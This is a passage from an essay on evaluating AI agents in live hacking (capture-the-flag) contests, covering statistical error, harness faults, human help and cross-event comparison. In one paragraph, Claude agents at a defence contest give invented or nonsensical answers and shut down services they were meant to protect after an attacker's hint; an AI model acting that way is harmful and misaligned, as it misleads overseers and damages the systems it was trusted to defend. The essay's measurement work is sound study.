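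The same model solved between 3 and 12 challenges depending on the harness. Tang and colleagues attribute this mostly to how freely the model could act. The two better harnesses let it type any command and install any tools it needed, while the other two restricted it to a fixed set of tools and had poor support for programs and websites that require back-and-forth interaction. The harness made little difference for Haiku 3.5, which could not do much in any of them.

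Afterwards, the developers of the proprietary agent had it retry the five challenges it had failed, with occasional human guidance. It solved two of them, raising its total to 5,700 points, which would have won the contest. On its first attempt at one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to start a program with a graphical window on a computer that had no display. A person told it to read the code instead, supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the program. The agent did the rest. A few sentences of advice can determine whether a challenge counts as solved, but published accounts of contests seldom describe advice in this much detail.

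### NeuroGrid

In November 2025, Hack The Box held a contest called NeuroGrid, in which human-only teams and teams with AI agents worked separately on the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges, two in binary exploitation and one involving a blockchain.

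The typical AI team did much worse than the best AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved an average of 27% of the set, or about 10 challenges, while human-only teams averaged 16%, or about 6. Hack The Box attributes the difference to AI, but teams chose whether to use AI, and people who had built a hacking agent before the contest may well have been more serious competitors to begin with.

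CAI placed first among the AI teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe it as dominant and report that it captured 41 of 45 flags, which is consistent with solving 32 of 36 challenges if it missed one flag in each of the other four. They conclude that Jeopardy-style contests "have become a solved game for well-engineered AI agents". The organiser's figures do not support that conclusion, since a human team solved all 36 challenges, including three that no agent solved. It is also unclear how autonomous CAI was. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call it autonomous but mention that people can steer it, and Hack The Box describes all the AI teams as having humans in the loop.

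*Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), an account by the entrant who came fifth, reports 38 of 45 flags and no challenges solved by hand. 0ca started with a free model, Grok 4.1 Fast, which solved eight challenges. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved ten more in the same harness. The agents solved another five in a more interactive set-up that 0ca labels human-in-the-loop, then seven more, one of them only partly, after 0ca switched to Claude Code and finally to Codex with a GPT-5.1 model. When an agent gave up, 0ca encouraged it to try something else. The final score is therefore the combined result of several models managed by a person.

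CAI's other results from 2025 need similar care. In a contest on industrial control systems run by the security company Dragos, it solved 32 of 34 challenges and finished sixth. It had already run out of challenges it could solve when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues paused it halfway through the 48 hours, although they link its sixth place to the pause. Of the five teams ahead of it, two had the same score as CAI and three had 1,000 points more, the value of one of the two challenges it failed. Points were not a reliable guide to difficulty. In one 400-point challenge, players had to analyse a program without running it, and CAI found the flag by listing the readable text in the file and searching for the word "flag".

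CAI also solved 58 challenges at Pointer Overflow, a university contest, but it entered on day 51 of 64. Human players had already had seven weeks to post hints or flags publicly. Nothing suggests that CAI used any, but challenges that have been out that long offer less protection against leaked answers than new ones do.

### Live contests in 2026

Several results from early 2026 are close to the maximum score. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, the developer Qiushi reports that his team of Claude agents, running unattended, solved 40 of the 44 challenges at BearcatCTF in 24 hours. An agent running on Claude Opus chose which challenges to attempt and when to abandon them, and another running on Claude Sonnet worked on solving them.

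At BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest of easy to medium difficulty, the winning team from the company Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes the team's agent, which runs several models on a challenge at once, each in its own container, while a coordinating model passes useful findings between them. The win is weak evidence of greater hacking skill, since 15 other teams also solved every challenge and speed decided the order.

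A participant's account in Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) suggests that such engineering mainly increased speed. The participant, a security consultant, opened Claude Code with Opus 4.6 in several windows, gave it a one-line prompt and occasionally steered it in a better direction. This approach solved almost every challenge on a $100-a-month subscription. The exceptions were a few challenges that involved finding public information about people or places. The participant reports that neither Claude Code nor Codex could handle these, so a person may have contributed to some of the perfect scores.

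Agents did less well against stronger opposition. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), an article in the South Korean outlet Newsway, reports that in July 2026 an AI entrant reached the finals of Codegate, a leading international contest, for the first time and came 18th in the general division. Some of its opponents also used AI, and according to the article the winners owed much of their success to how they combined several models. A low place against such opponents is weaker evidence of the agent's own ability than it would have been in 2024.

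Anthropic also returned to the Western collegiate defence contest in March 2026, with 30 to 40 Claude agents. They came fifth of nine teams, one place higher than in 2025. In *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, qweary (2026), a volunteer on the attacking side, recalls that the agents kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. They answered a huge number of the business requests that organisers send to every team, but the organisers judged more than half of the answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. After the attackers sent a message hinting that some of the agents' files were malicious, the agents began shutting down services they were supposed to protect.

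In 2026 some of the attackers had their own Claude agents, and the students had Claude credits from Anthropic. Because the attackers and the competing students had changed along with the model, the move from sixth to fifth does not measure progress.

Other contests now mix agents and people so closely that nobody can tell what an agent solved on its own. In a Hack The Box contest for company teams, 46 active agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, according to *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026). Those agents belonged to teams with human members, who could have done any amount of the work before an agent submitted a flag.

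### How much of the rise is progress

The scores did not rise steadily over time. In the same month of 2025, agents solved 95% of the challenges at AI vs. Humans and 32% at Cyber Apocalypse, and the next month they solved none at a third contest. The 100% score at BSidesSF a year later was about triple the Cyber Apocalypse score but close to the AI vs. Humans score. Neither comparison controls for difficulty, categories, running time or human help.

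Comparing the same contest across years is safer. In 2025, only the winning team at BSidesSF came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams did, and at least 25 teams solved even the least-solved challenge. Include Security's consultant, who played both years, says the challenges had not become much easier, and that tough binary exploitation challenges which agents solved in 2026 would almost certainly have gone unsolved the year before. The timing also matches the jump that players described to Macaulay and colleagues. Still, the comparison relies on one player's judgement of difficulty, and nobody ran a 2025 agent on the 2026 challenges to settle the matter.

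In the William & Mary tests, all the models faced the same 17 challenges. In the best harness, Haiku 3.5 solved 3, Opus 4.1 solved 10 and Sonnet 4.5 solved 12. Anthropic released Haiku 3.5 in late 2024, Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so the gain took less than a year. Part of the gain reflects model size, because Haiku is the smallest and cheapest line of Claude models. But size can't explain why Sonnet 4.5 beat the more expensive Opus 4.1 in all four harnesses.

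AI has made progress at the hardest contests, but that progress is poorly documented. After the zero scores of April 2025, GPT-5 solved a few difficult challenges at ASIS and CorCTF with a person relaying messages. Include Security reports that language models helped greatly with two challenges at the DEF CON contest that August, and that by December agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another expert event. As of April 2026, it judged that agents could not solve most of the challenges at either event on their own. These are players' impressions, without the counts available for easier contests.

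The public record probably also over-represents successes, because entrants decide whether to write up a contest after they know the result, and developers promoting an agent have little reason to report a poor one. Anthropic's list is unusually informative because it includes two contests in which Claude solved nothing. Outsiders don't know how many contests most other agents entered.

The models used in these contests, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini at BSidesSF, are no longer the strongest. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest cyber range that AISI had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent has to break into, usually in many connected steps, so beating one doesn't show how many CTF challenges an agent would solve. But the result makes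 it likely that current agents would solve more at a contest like PlaidCTF than the agents of early 2026 could.

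## What one run under contest conditions can show

Most agents have had a single run at each live contest they entered. A successful run proves that an agent can solve a challenge, if the trace shows a genuine attack, but a failed run does not prove that it can't. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a single run would have had a 70% chance of failing.

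A contest score combines results from many challenges, which evens out some of the luck. But the score also depends on which challenges the organisers happened to write, and on accidents such as a late start or a faulty tool.

### Two sources of chance

An agent might have a 90% chance of solving each challenge of one kind and a 10% chance for each of another kind. If organisers write both kinds equally often, its average chance is 50%, which is the skill a tester wants to measure. In a contest with 20 challenges, its score can differ from 50% because the organisers happened to set 12 challenges of the kind that suits it instead of 10, or because it failed a few challenges it would usually solve.

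Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. Let *p* be the agent's chance of solving a given challenge, *n* the number of challenges and *m* the number of runs. If the challenges are a random sample of those that organisers might set, and the runs are independent, then:

variance of the score = Var(*p*) ÷ *n* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)] ÷ (*n* × *m*)

The first term comes from the choice of challenges. Var(*p*) is large when the agent finds some challenges much easier than others. The second term comes from the agent's luck on the day. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is zero for a challenge that the agent always or never solves, and largest when the agent has a 50% chance of solving it. E stands for the average over all challenges. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly how far a score typically falls from the agent's true average.

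In the example, every *p* is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, so Var(*p*) is 0.4², or 0.16. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With 20 challenges and one run, the variance is 0.16 ÷ 20 + 0.09 ÷ 20 = 0.0125, and the standard deviation is 11.2 percentage points. Ten runs reduce it only to 9.2 points, because more runs shrink only the second term. An unlimited number of runs would still leave 8.9 points, while a single run on 40 challenges gives 7.9.

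Repeats would help more if the agent's chances were less extreme. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in an example of Miller's, ten runs on 20 challenges instead of one would cut the standard deviation from 11.2 points to 7.1. Results on old challenges suggest that real agents' chances are more extreme than that. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which two models each made ten attempts at 79 InterCode-CTF tasks. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 49% of the tasks, and the other on 57%. Evenly spread chances would have produced such a mix on about 82% of tasks, and the first example's chances of 10% and 90% on about 65%, so the models' real chances were probably even more extreme than in the first example. Uncertainty about their success rates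 fell over the first five runs and then levelled off.

The 11-point figure is probably too small for a real contest, because the challenges are not independent. A few people often write the whole set, and an agent that does well on one of an author's cryptography puzzles will tend to do well on that author's others. In a reading test that Miller gives as an example, many questions concerned the same passages, and allowing for this tripled the calculated error.

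### Comparing two agents on the same challenges

Repeated runs are much more useful for deciding which of two agents is better. If both attempt the same 20 challenges, an easy set raises both scores, and most of the error from the choice of challenges cancels out. What remains is mainly run-to-run luck, which repeats do reduce. For two agents like the one in the example, the standard deviations in percentage points are:

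| What the tester wants to estimate | One run each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's average chance of solving such challenges | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| The difference between two agents on separate sets of 20 | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| The difference between two agents on the same 20 | 9.5 | 3.0 |

The last row assumes that both agents find the same challenges easy. If their chances of success had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, the two figures would be 10.3 and 5.0 as estimates of the difference in general skill. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on a range of tests and found that run-to-run variation usually outweighs the error from the choice of questions in such comparisons. Extra runs help most when run-to-run variation is the larger of the two.

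If two agents each attempt the same 20 challenges once, one must solve about four more than the other before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. With ten runs each, an average lead of just over one challenge is enough.

A single run can settle little about which agent is better, even when the scores are well apart. In the AI vs. Humans contest, several agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges and two solved 14. No AI team solved the remaining challenge, so each agent with 19 solves had solved everything that the agents with 14 did, plus five more challenges. If two equally good agents differed on five challenges, one of them would win all five one time in 16, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

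The gap between 19 solves and the next agent's 18 is even weaker evidence. In *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) suggests counting how many tasks would have to be removed before a lead disappeared, and treats the lead as fragile if that number is a fifth of the tasks or fewer. Removing one of the 20 challenges could erase this lead.

### How much agents vary from run to run

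The best measurements of run-to-run variation come from programming tests, which are larger than any CTF suite. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The highest and lowest scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points. This variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 7.5 points on 20. The example's figure of 6.7 points for run-to-run luck is therefore realistic.

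Some of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. But Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation when they set the temperature to zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word. Small differences in how the computers carry out the arithmetic can change a word here and there. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Once one agent issues a different command, it sees different output and may end up with a different strategy.

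*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists several sources of variation outside the model: ambiguous instructions, tool errors, slow or overloaded services, and the rules for timeouts and retries. Scores on a long task can differ greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using office software, one model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run at a task and 0.10 on its third. The study attributes such swings to the many decisions in a long task, since runs can diverge at each one. Hard CTF challenges also require many decisions, so their results may well be the least repeatable.

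Scores can vary more between repeated runs of the same setup than they do because of the effects testers want to study. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the model, the budget and the information given to agents on four tasks. Run-to-run noise accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, more than all those changes combined.

### Nineteen out of twenty

A tester can at least report the uncertainty in a single score, usually as a 95% interval, which is a range calculated by a method that should include the true value 95% of the time. The textbook formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution and works badly with so few challenges. For 19 solves out of 20, it gives a range from 85% to 105%, although no agent can solve more than 100% of its challenges. For no solves, the range has no width, as if the agent could certainly never solve a challenge.

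Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older method that is more reliable in small samples. For an agent that solves 19 of 20 challenges, the Wilson interval runs from about 76% to 99%. For an agent that solves none of the 20, it runs from 0% to 16%, so that agent might still solve one in eight similar challenges.

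The interval accounts for luck, but not for a change in the kind of challenge or in the working conditions. Palisade's Claude Code agent, one of those that solved 19 of 20 challenges, solved only 5 of 62 (8%) at Cyber Apocalypse a week later, far below the bottom of the interval.

### Accidents that become part of the score

Petrov and Volkov blame Palisade's result at Cyber Apocalypse on the harness, which was not designed to work with the external machines that about two thirds of the challenges required. A leaderboard shows the same five solves whether the model was weak or the harness could not reach the target. Readers know about this fault because the harness's builders disclosed it, but nobody knows how many of those challenges the model would have solved with a working connection.

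Some accidents are easier to correct for. At AI vs. Humans, where speed counted in the final ranking, an Anthropic researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic later adjusted Claude's solve times as if it had started on time, which would have moved it from 30th to 22nd overall and from fourth to first among the AI teams. The correction is reasonable because the late start delayed every solve by the same amount. The late start probably didn't change the number of solves, since the contest lasted two days.

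No such correction is possible for the qualifier of the Western collegiate defence contest, where Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. Claude had a better tool at the regional final seven weeks later, but the opponents and attacks had changed too. Anthropic says the old tool held Claude back, but it has no second run of the qualifier with which to measure by how much.

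It can even be unclear whether an accident was the model's fault. One server at the regional final displayed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to everyone who logged in. The animation's output filled Claude's working memory. A fresh copy of Claude then took over with an automatic summary, but it lost track of the login attempt and never got into the server. A human would have ignored the animation, so this was a weakness of the system as entered, but a harness that cut off long, repetitive output might have removed it.

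Computing power also affects scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the same command-line tasks in the same harness with six allowances of memory and processing power. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, partly because the strict limit caused programs to crash. The largest allowances also let the agent use approaches that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages. Lee and colleagues ran all their agents on one server with six processor cores. A larger machine might have raised the agents' scores in the live contests, but the researchers can't go back and check.

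Such faults tend to be found when a test can be repeated. In the joint exercise, agents on one InterCode-CTF task were told to use encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error in the task description. Both models failed another task all ten times, and the transcripts showed that the test environment could not find the web address of a file the agents needed. A keyword search found signs of faults like these in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. These percentages are upper limits on the share of failures the faults caused, because an agent can run into a fault and still fail for another reason.

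### What nobody can test after the contest

To find out why an agent failed, a tester would normally change one thing and run it again. Once a contest has ended, the tester can't do this under the original conditions, because players publish writeups and some organisers shut down their servers. The model may also become unavailable, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did before Lee and colleagues had finished their experiments. Replaying the challenges later with internet access blocked is a different test, though it can still answer some questions.

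Repeating a test with a higher token limit can show whether the limit caused a model's failures. In the joint exercise, one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench tasks. When the testers doubled the limit, the model solved hardly any more tasks, and the transcripts from its InterCode-CTF runs showed it repeating the same plans and commands. After a single run in a live contest, the testers could have blamed the limit for the failures, and nobody could have shown that they were wrong.

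The same applies to a change of harness. Tang and colleagues could show how much the harness mattered at the William & Mary contest only because they entered four harnesses from the start. A team that entered one and later thought of a better design would have to wait for another contest, with different challenges, to test it.

The effect of human help is the hardest to separate from a model's own skill. Claude solved 32 challenges at picoCTF, partly through conversations with a researcher. It is unknown how many it would have solved without them, and a new attempt might not show this because the solutions have been public since March 2025.

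People can repair the faults they find in a reusable test, then rerun it to measure the effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks. Correcting these raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order. The organisers of a contest can also correct a broken challenge, but they can't rerun the contest. However, a broken challenge usually affects every team, so it distorts an agent's score more than its rank.

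### Is a single run more honest?

Anthropic sees an advantage in these restrictions. It says a contest gives "an honest snapshot of the model's capabilities" because there is time to run a model but not to improve it. Entrants also don't know the challenges in advance and get no second chance at them. On a static suite, developers can adjust prompts and tools until the score rises, then publish only the final figure. Some of that gain may be specific to the suite.

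This is a good argument if the aim is to learn how a finished system copes with unfamiliar problems. It is weaker if the aim is to learn what a model could do for a determined attacker, who can spend weeks improving a harness. Petrov and Volkov give examples of how much a first attempt can understate a model's ability. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported that models succeeded in 5% of its buffer overflow tests, and Google's Project Zero later raised this to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On the suite's advanced memory corruption tests, the rate rose from 24% to 76%. A result recorded before those changes would have been accurate for the original agent but badly misleading about the danger.

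People can also adjust things during an event despite the time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that entrants can try new prompts as they go, and its own set-up changed partway through picoCTF. A contest doesn't prevent selective reporting either.

### Getting more out of one event

The simplest improvement is to run several independent copies of the same agent during the contest. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at AI vs. Humans, but they worked on different challenges, which made Claude faster without showing how reliable it was. Measuring reliability requires each copy to attempt every challenge without seeing the others' notes or flags. A proxy like the one in CTFusion makes this possible with a single team account. The contests' time limits may still allow too few copies, as Lee and colleagues found.

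Running five copies of each agent would bring most of the benefit. For the two agents in the example, five runs each on the same challenges would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 9.5 points to 4.2, and five more runs each would reduce it only to 3.0. The best agent at the William & Mary contest cost about $96, so five runs of one agent at that price would cost less than $500.

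But copies that run side by side share the same conditions. If all five have the same broken connection, they will all fail, and their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is. Anthropic's infrastructure study mentions that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the services that run the models are busier at some hours, and recommends spreading runs over several days. In a contest, though, a copy that starts on the second day is more likely to come across a leaked solution.

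Entering several configurations at once helps to separate the model's effect on the result from the harness's, provided that the configurations differ in the part that fails. At Cyber Apocalypse, all three of Palisade's agents did badly, but another team's agent, CAI, did much better. Someone who saw only Palisade's results could have wrongly concluded that the contest was too hard for the AI of the time. Configurations from different developers are therefore a better safeguard than variations by one team. But to learn which part of a harness matters, a tester should change one part at a time.

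Published traces make up for some of the missing reruns. A trace from Cyber Apocalypse could show whether an agent had reached a server and failed to break in, or had never managed to connect. Traces also allow credit for partial progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) divided ten old challenges into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the target. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag of any challenge, so every agent would have scored zero on flags alone. Measured by checkpoints, the best model completed 35% of the work on average.

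Al-Kaswan and colleagues took their checkpoints from public writeups. A tester could do the same for a live contest by saving the agent's traces and scoring them after the writeups appear, when it is too late for the writeups to help the agent. This would have made Claude's two scores of zero in April 2025 far more informative. The method works best when a challenge has only one route to the flag, as all ten of these did. An agent that found another route would miss checkpoints even if it made no mistakes.

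An entrant could still run five copies and report the best. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing a run after seeing the results. In the example, the best of five runs on a typical set of 20 challenges would score about 58%, although the agent's average is 50%. Publishing a written plan before the contest would make such a choice visible. The plan should name the contests, the agents, the number of copies and the budget, and say what help people may give and when they will stop a run.

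The plan should also include a rehearsal and a rule for technical faults. Trying the harness on a few old challenges the day before, including one with a remote server, would probably have exposed Palisade's problem. The rule might allow a restart when the agent can't reach a server that works from an ordinary computer, but not when it has failed to solve a challenge. Without such a rule, entrants have to decide during the contest what counts as a fault, and they will be more inclined to look for one when the score is low.

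## Comparing scores when each challenge set is used once

If an agent solves 50% of the challenges at one contest and 30% at the next, the scores alone can't show whether the agent got worse or the second contest was harder. The score of Palisade's Claude Code agent fell from 95% to 8% in a week, though the agent had not lost any skill.

Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams, states the problem precisely. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each agent has an ability *θ*, each challenge has a difficulty *b*, and:

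chance of solving the challenge = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the result. A 50% chance of success means that the two are equal, and a 30% chance means that difficulty exceeds ability by 0.85. A fall from 50% to 30% could therefore mean that the agent lost 0.85 units of ability, that the challenges became 0.85 units harder, or some of both. A static suite avoids this problem by keeping the challenges the same. A live contest replaces them all, so comparing two events requires something else that stays the same, such as the human players or another agent.

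### Old models can take new tests

Suppose that one contest took place in March 2025 and another in March 2026, and that two models have training cutoffs in December 2024 and December 2025:

| Training cutoff | March 2025 contest | March 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | New to the model | New to the model |
| December 2025 | Solutions may be in the training data | New to the model |

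The newer model can never take the 2025 contest under the same conditions as the older one, because the challenges are no longer new. A fair comparison therefore requires running both models in the 2026 contest while it is underway.

An older model can be rerun only while it is still available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was withdrawn before Lee and colleagues could rerun it. For *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters wanted to test GPT-4 and early Gemini and Claude models, but they were no longer publicly available. Peters could still run GPT-2, from 2019, because its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are free to download. A model with downloadable weights is therefore the safest choice for comparisons over several years.

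Testers also need to record the exact version of each model, because a model can change while keeping its name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Human solve times as a common scale

A challenge that took people six hours at one contest is presumably about as hard as one that took them six hours at another. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, used this idea to build a metric called the 50% time horizon. An agent's horizon is how long people need for the tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a horizon of one hour at both contests did equally well at both, even if it scored 50% at one and 30% at the other.

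To calculate the horizon, a tester notes how long people took on each challenge and whether the agent solved it, then fits a curve:

chance of solving the challenge = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*a*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *a* determines how quickly success falls as challenges get longer. If *h* is one hour and *a* is 1, the agent has a 50% chance on a one-hour challenge and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. It has an 80% chance on a 15-minute challenge, so its horizon would be 15 minutes if the tester required 80% reliability.

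Petrov and Volkov applied the method to Cyber Apocalypse, where agents had left enough challenges unsolved to fit a curve. They timed human participants from when they first downloaded a challenge's files or started its server until they submitted the flag. They report that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about one hour.

The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* instead gives 78 minutes for top human teams. This comes from Petrov and Volkov's chart, which covers only the top 1% of teams and marks the horizon at 1.3 hours. 1.3 hours is 78 minutes, but the 1.3 is rounded, so the chart supports anything from 75 to 81 minutes even before statistical error. The bigger problem is that Petrov and Volkov cite this chart for their claim about a median participant, although the median among the top 1% of teams is not the median among everyone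 who entered.

They also recalculated the horizon using different shares of the top teams, and the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. "About an hour" is therefore a fair rough figure, but it's unclear which teams it describes. The estimates may be stable partly because only teams that solved a challenge have a solve time, and for the hardest challenges those are strong teams whichever group the tester picks.

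Other choices affect the estimate more. In July 2025, Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models, a tenth of Palisade's figure. Peters used the time of the first team to solve each Cybench task, and used those times in part to estimate times for two other CTF suites. Peters acknowledges that a first-solve time is the fastest in a group, not the time a typical expert would need. Peters also allowed each agent only one attempt and at most 25 commands or other tool calls on the harder suites. These differences probably explain much of the gap, so comparing the two figures reveals little about whether AI improved or declined between March and July.

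Elapsed time can also include hours when nobody is working. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of attacks on AI systems, includes a challenge that 82% of human players solved, in an average of 41.6 hours. Models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. Most of the human players who solved it had probably left the challenge open while they did something else.

There is some evidence that human solve time does reflect difficulty for agents. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of each Cybench task based on which models had solved it, then converted the estimates into predicted human times. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the actual first-solve time. But the analysis left out tasks that no model had solved, where people and models may differ most.

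At the William & Mary contest, people and agents found different challenges hard. Tang and colleagues report that 44% of human teams solved one logic challenge, compared with about 92% of the agents. In reverse engineering, the agents' solve rate was about 10 percentage points below the humans'. The same agent would therefore look weaker at an event with more reverse engineering, even if scores were adjusted for human solve times. Human teams also increasingly use AI, and Macaulay and colleagues describe cryptography challenges being solved at speeds implausible for humans, so shorter solve times no longer necessarily mean easier challenges.

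Measuring experts separately avoids some of these problems. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 Lyptus Research study, involving ten professionals, that put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview solved almost all of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, so the tests could no longer put a firm upper limit on the models' horizons.

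Human players make results easier to compare across programming contests than across hacking contests, because Codeforces players carry a rating from one contest to the next. *CodeElo* (2025) uses contestants' ratings to calculate the rating that a model's result corresponds to. CTFtime's ranking of hacking teams can't replace these ratings, because its event weights are a poor guide to difficulty.

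### A reference agent at both events

A tester can avoid relying on human times by entering the same reference agent in every contest. Suppose this agent solves 10 of 40 challenges at event A and, a year later, 6 of 40 at event B. A new agent, trained after A's solutions became public, enters only B and solves 20 of 40. The tester then needs to estimate how many it would have solved at A.

The calculation uses odds, the number of challenges solved divided by the number not solved:

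- At B, the reference agent's odds are 6 ÷ 34 = 0.176, and the new agent's are 20 ÷ 20 = 1.
- The odds ratio is 1 ÷ 0.176 = 5.67.
- At A, the reference agent's odds are 10 ÷ 30 = 0.333, so the new agent's predicted odds are 0.333 × 5.67 = 1.89.
- Odds of 1.89 correspond to a success rate of 1.89 ÷ 2.89, or about 65%.

The new agent would therefore have solved about 26 challenges at A. Another agent that scored 60% at A would look better than the new agent, which scored 50% at B, but the new agent's adjusted score is higher.

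Multiplying the scores themselves would be simpler but, unlike using odds, can predict scores above 100%. The new agent solved 3.33 times as many challenges as the reference agent at B. If the reference agent had solved 15 of the 40 challenges at A, the same ratio would predict 50 solves for the new agent.

The reference agent has to be the same at both events, with the same model version, harness, number of attempts, rules on human help and budget. A larger budget at B would make B look easier than it was. AISI limits its tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, even though this understates what the models can do. In another study, AISI found that raising the limit meaningfully lengthened the estimated time horizons.

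The main weakness is the small number of solves. A standard approximation gives the variance of the logarithm of the odds as 1 ÷ solved + 1 ÷ unsolved. The prediction combines three scores, so its variance is the sum of six such terms:

1/6 + 1/34 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/10 + 1/30 = 0.43

The resulting 95% interval for the new agent's success rate at A runs from about 34% to 87%, so its apparent lead over the agent that scored 60% there is very weak evidence that it is better. The largest term, 1/6, comes from the reference agent's six solves at B. If the reference agent had solved four challenges there, the prediction would have been 75%, and if it had solved eight, 57%. With four times as many challenges at each event and the same percentages, the interval would still run from 50% to 78%. These intervals are rough because they treat the two agents' results at B as independent, although both agents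 attempted the same challenges.

A reference agent that solves none or all of the challenges at an event can't be used in this calculation, because its odds are zero or infinite. As agents improve, a tester has to introduce a stronger reference agent before the old one becomes unusable, and run both at one or more events so that results measured against each can be compared.

### When the advantage is not constant

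Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the new agent's advantage is the same on every challenge. Suppose that half the challenges at B were cryptography. The reference agent solved three cryptography challenges and three others, while the new agent solved 17 cryptography challenges and three others, so its whole advantage was in cryptography. If A had only four cryptography challenges and the reference agent solved one of them and nine others, the new agent would probably have solved at most about 13 of the 40, or 33%, which is half the predicted rate.

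The scores also depend on the range of difficulty. If A consisted of 10 challenges that both agents always solve and 30 that are far too hard for either, both would score 25%, even if the new agent were much better at challenges of intermediate difficulty.

Palisade's two contests in March 2025 show how far off the method's predictions can be. In Petrov and Volkov's results, React and Plan, which can serve as the reference agent, solved 14 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans and 2 of 62 at Cyber Apocalypse. CAI and the Claude Code agent each solved 19 at the first event, so the method predicts about 13 solves for each at the second. CAI solved 20 and the Claude Code agent solved 5. Scores from the first event could not reflect the trouble that Palisade's harnesses had with remote servers. The prediction was also unstable because the two agents scored near the maximum at the first event. With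 18 solves there instead of 19, it would have fallen from about 13 to 7.

Better harnesses would remove that problem, but current models also have different strengths. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on finding and repairing security flaws in 250 software projects. The four best agents averaged between 64% and 67%, but no agent led in all ten classes of weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 led in three classes, GPT-6 Astra in three, Gemini 4 Argon in two and Muse Wonder in one, and the remaining class was a tie. In four attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

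Some of these changes in the lead must be chance, since the agents were so close overall and each class had only 17 to 40 tasks. The tasks also test defence rather than attack. Still, the results make it hard to believe that one agent has a constant advantage over another of similar strength. Calculating each category separately would help, but a contest may have only five or six challenges in a category, which makes the error much larger.

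### Linking more than two events

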